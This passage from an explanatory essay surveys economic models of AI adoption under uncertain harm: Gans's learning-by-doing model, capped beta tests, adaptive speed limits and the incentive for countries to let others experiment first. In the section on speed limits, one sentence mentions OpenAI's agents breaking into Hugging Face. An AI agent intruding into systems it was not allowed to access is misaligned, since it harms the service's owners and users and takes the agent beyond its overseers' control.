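When the damage d is lower, the planner adopts over a wider range of priors, although learning accounts for less of that range. With a prior of 0.7, for instance, reducing the damage from 2 to 1.5 moves her from no adoption to full adoption. Gans therefore describes reducing harm and adopting faster in order to learn as substitutes. He also writes that lowering d reduces the return to learning and hence the rate of adoption, but this decline is limited to adoption motivated by learning, and total adoption does not fall.

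With lab learning and irreversible adoption, a smaller d makes AI more attractive and weakens the reason to wait for test results, so both effects favor adopting sooner. With a detection rate of 0.5, cutting d from 2 to 1.5 raises the highest prior at which the planner adopts immediately from 0.41 to 0.58.

Gans also wants governments to support a wider variety of AI designs. Companies and scientists have incentives to concentrate on the designs that do best on established benchmarks. If the dominant design turned out to be harmful, the alternatives might be too far behind to replace it. He compares this with nuclear power, where early choices followed military needs more than safety or efficiency and later proved hard to change. Public funding for neglected designs would give regulators an alternative to switch to, which would make discovering harm more useful.

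Gans calls for making adoption easier to reverse for the same reason. For example, a hospital that learns its AI is harmful can stop using it only if staff can still work without it.

The small-scale experiments that Gans recommends instead of a pause would reveal little in the two-period model, but differences between national policies could serve as much larger experiments. A country that pauses can learn from the experience of countries that do not, so their learning by doing works like lab learning for the country that waits. But Gans points out that each country may prefer to let others take the risk, and the world as a whole then learns too little.

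## How economists have responded

Few economists have built on Gans's adoption model so far. In June 2026, the research database RePEc listed four works that cite his working paper, one of which he wrote himself. Another studies AI's effect on corporate innovation. The other two are *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (2024), by Steven Callander and Hongyi Li, and Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025), which is about policymakers and the rise of a new interest group. The true number of citing works is higher, because some later papers cite the journal version instead.

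Economic Policy's programme for the Brussels panel scheduled Galasso to comment on the paper before a general discussion, and the journal's website links to a recording of the day's sessions. Gans had already drawn on Galasso's research with Hong Luo. One of their studies found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, which Gans took as a warning that even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. He cited another, on radiation devices, to show that an industry may develop safer technology once concerns about harm surface. If AI companies did the same, discovering a harm could lead them to fix the technology instead of withdrawing it, and learning from use would be more valuable.

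Acemoglu spoke later that day on a different subject, AI's effect on economic output, which he expects to be modest, according to Economic Policy. Smaller benefits would weaken the case for adopting AI to learn about it. With damage of 2 and reversible adoption, Gans's planner adopts AI at prior probabilities of harm up to 0.655 if the benefit is 1, but only up to 0.388 if the benefit is 0.5.

### Experiments in a few sectors

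The final version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper appeared in September 2024, seven months after Gans's working paper. In it, they wrote that early adoption might help society learn about misuse in general or about safe use in a particular sector. It might therefore make sense to try the technology in a few sectors first, an idea they left for future work. This passage did not originate as a reply to Gans, since their draft of July 2023 already made almost the same suggestion. The draft also defended the idea that society can learn without wide adoption, which they called "not unreasonable".

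They also mentioned that early adoption may increase the risks, which would work against Gans's argument. If wider use made a disaster more likely, the planner would have to weigh that against what she learned.

The planner would learn more from experiments in a few sectors if all sectors faced the same danger. Acemoglu and Lensman noted that their results are the same whether a single disaster threatens the whole economy or each sector faces its own, but the difference matters once learning depends on use. The planner can learn about a shared danger by using AI where damage would be low, but if each sector has its own, she can find out what AI does to schools only by using it in schools.

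### Testing on a limited group of users

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyze a developer who can release an AI system to everyone or first beta test it on a limited group. After the test, the developer decides whether to release the system widely or withdraw it. The developer bears only part of the harm to other people and expects that harm to be smaller than society does.

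Economists disagree about which kind of learning this is. Gans likened it to lab learning, because a test produces information without general adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo grouped it with Gans's own model, as learning by doing. Both were citing a 2023 version of the paper, but the 2026 version suggests what the disagreement turns on. In that version, the probability that a test on n users produces information is

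(n / κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is a number between 0 and 1. If κ is the whole population and α is close to 1, the formula is nearly the same as Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering a harm equals the adoption rate. If α is close to 0, a tiny group is enough, and the test is in effect a lab. With α at 0.5, a test on 1% of κ has a 10% chance of producing information. With α at 0.1, it has a 63% chance.

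This makes a large difference to Gans's pessimist with a prior of 0.6. If use at 5% of the possible level were certain to expose any harm, she would expect to lose only 0.01 during the trial. Her total payoff would be 0.35, compared with 0.16 from adopting fully at once and 0.36 from a perfect lab. Small experiments, which Gans recommends but his own model hardly supports, would then be clearly the best choice. The assumption that a small trial would expose any harm is plausible for faults that show up user by user, such as bad medical advice. It is less plausible for effects on employment or public debate, which may appear only when many people use AI.

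Guerreiro and colleagues find that a developer left alone releases too widely. When society's uncertainty about harm is moderate, the developer may skip the test and release to everyone. When it is high enough for the developer to test too, the developer tests on more people than society would want. The best number of test users, as a share of κ, is

(αΛN / κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of 1. N is the population, and Λ is the expected later gain from acting on what the test reveals, divided by the expected loss from use during the test, both per user. If κ equals N, α is 0.5 and society's Λ is 0.4, society wants a test on 4% of people. A developer who ignores much of the harm might have a Λ of 1 and test on 25%.

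Taxes do not easily stop developers from releasing AI too widely. If developers had to pay for harm after it occurred, optimistic ones would expect to pay little and would still release too widely. A tax set in advance could charge optimistic developers more, but they would then pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator does better by capping the number of test users and then approving or withdrawing the system according to the results. The regulator does not need to know what a developer believes, because every developer in the model wants to release at least as widely as is best for society and so tests on as many users as the cap allows.

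They call this outcome socially optimal, but they judge it by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator were too pessimistic and the developer right, the cap would be too low but would still be optimal in the model.

Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that firms would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026.

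In their main analysis, they assume that a release can be reversed. To model an irreversible release, they give the second period no weight, which makes testing worthless. The regulator then approves any system with an expected net benefit and forbids the rest. Gans's treatment of irreversibility is less extreme, because what his planner learns can still guide later adoption.

### An adaptive speed limit

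In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits*, a firm controls the scale of a technology, which can rise but never fall. The firm learns both as the scale increases and as time passes at a given scale. The two kinds of learning can interact, as when a side effect of wide use becomes visible only after some years.

The technology is either good for society, which then gains from a larger scale, or bad, in which case a larger scale does more harm. The firm gains and loses in the same cases but is more willing to take risks, either because other people bear some of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the benefits. It may also know more than the regulator. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or how far the firm's interests differ from society's, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee, meaning the highest expected payoff that society can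 count on however the firm learns and whatever its interests are.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, with only its own information, and makes that path a ceiling for the firm. It revises how far the ceiling may rise as evidence arrives from use or with time. The firm may stay below the ceiling without penalty but may never exceed it.

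The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee more than the value of the regulator's own best path, because the firm might have no extra information. It then shows that the speed limit never delivers less than that value. A firm that likes risk more than society does will stay below the limit only if it has learned something worrying or wants to wait for news, and in either case society also gains from the slower pace.

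A simplified example with invented figures illustrates Gans's model. If the prior is 0.45 and adoption is irreversible, the planner's best first-period rate is 0.62, so the regulator caps adoption at 62%. A firm that bears 1.5 of the damage of 2 would like to adopt fully, so it goes up to the cap. The regulator raises the cap to 100% if no harm appears and leaves it unchanged if harm does. But if the firm privately discovers before it starts that AI is harmful, it adopts nothing, because it would lose 0.5 per unit. This spares society a loss of 1 per unit, even though the regulator never knew why the firm held back.

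A second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then of the policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit would never give the regulator a reason to replace it along the way. Under other policies, a firm that expects the rules to change might time its decisions to influence the change.

An earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), makes a clearer case for a hard ceiling. They describe a danger they call weak optimism: as long as no bad news arrives, a firm may stay just optimistic enough to continue at every step, even though society would stop if it held the same belief. They show that with no regulation, or with a tax proportional to the amount of development, society's worst-case loss can be unlimited. Gans's planner can safely treat no news as good news because she counts all of the damage, but a firm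 that counts only part of it can take development too far by following the same rule.

The theorems do not determine how fast AI should spread. They also depend on the firm being more willing than society to take risks, since a ceiling cannot speed up a firm that is too cautious. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 open letter was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them.

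Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to cases where people can make a harmful technology safe over time, which they assume is harder at a larger scale. Waiting then has a benefit besides learning, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when developers should take an extra period to learn about safety. In its basic scenario, they should learn first and develop afterwards. Delaying the learning leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected, so it is worthwhile only if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained early would have become less useful. Amodei's comparison of early models with bacteria implies both conditions.

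### What Gans left out

Gans acknowledged that his model contains no firms. This omission matters most after a harm is discovered. Suppose a firm keeps the whole benefit of 1 per unit but bears only 40% of the damage of 2. It still gains 0.2 per unit when the harm is known, so it continues. Society therefore benefits from learning about harms through use only if somebody can make the firm stop.

Firms may also need no encouragement to adopt. With a prior of 0.7, Gans's planner would not use AI at all, but this firm expects a gain of 0.44 per unit and adopts fully. So an argument that a planner should adopt faster than it otherwise would is not an argument for subsidizing firms. According to Gans, the 2023 version of the beta-testing paper found that firms generally have weaker incentives than society to learn about harm. A firm can release a product too widely and still care too little about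 learning from the release. Guerreiro and colleagues report that Callander and Li study how competition affects a regulator's ability to obtain firms' private information about harms.

The model also has a single planner, so it leaves out each country's temptation to let others experiment first. Suppose two identical countries both have a prior of 0.7 and can reverse adoption. The country that adopts first expects to lose 0.13 overall, while the other waits, learns from its experience and expects to gain 0.27. Together they would gain 0.14, but neither will go first. This happens whenever the prior is between 0.655 and about 0.737. A payment from the country that waits could solve the problem. Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent work by Lian and Schaab on how competition between countries affects their incentives to regulate AI.

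Finally, Gans left out the possibility that AI will concentrate economic and political power, as Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue many technologies have done. He doubted that wide use or lab tests could tell policymakers much about this, and thought it called for broader institutional reform. The omission could undermine his case for adopting early, which is strongest when adoption is reversible. If wide adoption made AI companies powerful enough to resist a later withdrawal, it would become irreversible, and the planner would have reason to hold back from the start.

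### Acting now or reacting later

Economists also disagree about when to act in the wider debate about AI. In 2026, hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology figures signed a statement that AI's economic consequences could be enormous, according to a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The signatories, who include the Nobel laureates Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, want action now. The economist John Cochrane prefers to react to harms when they appear.

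In Gans's model, reacting to harms after they appear works well if adoption is reversible. If it is not, even some optimists should hold back on adoption before any harm has appeared. Acting now need not mean slowing adoption, however, because a government that plans to react later must prepare in advance a way to detect harms and the power to withdraw AI.
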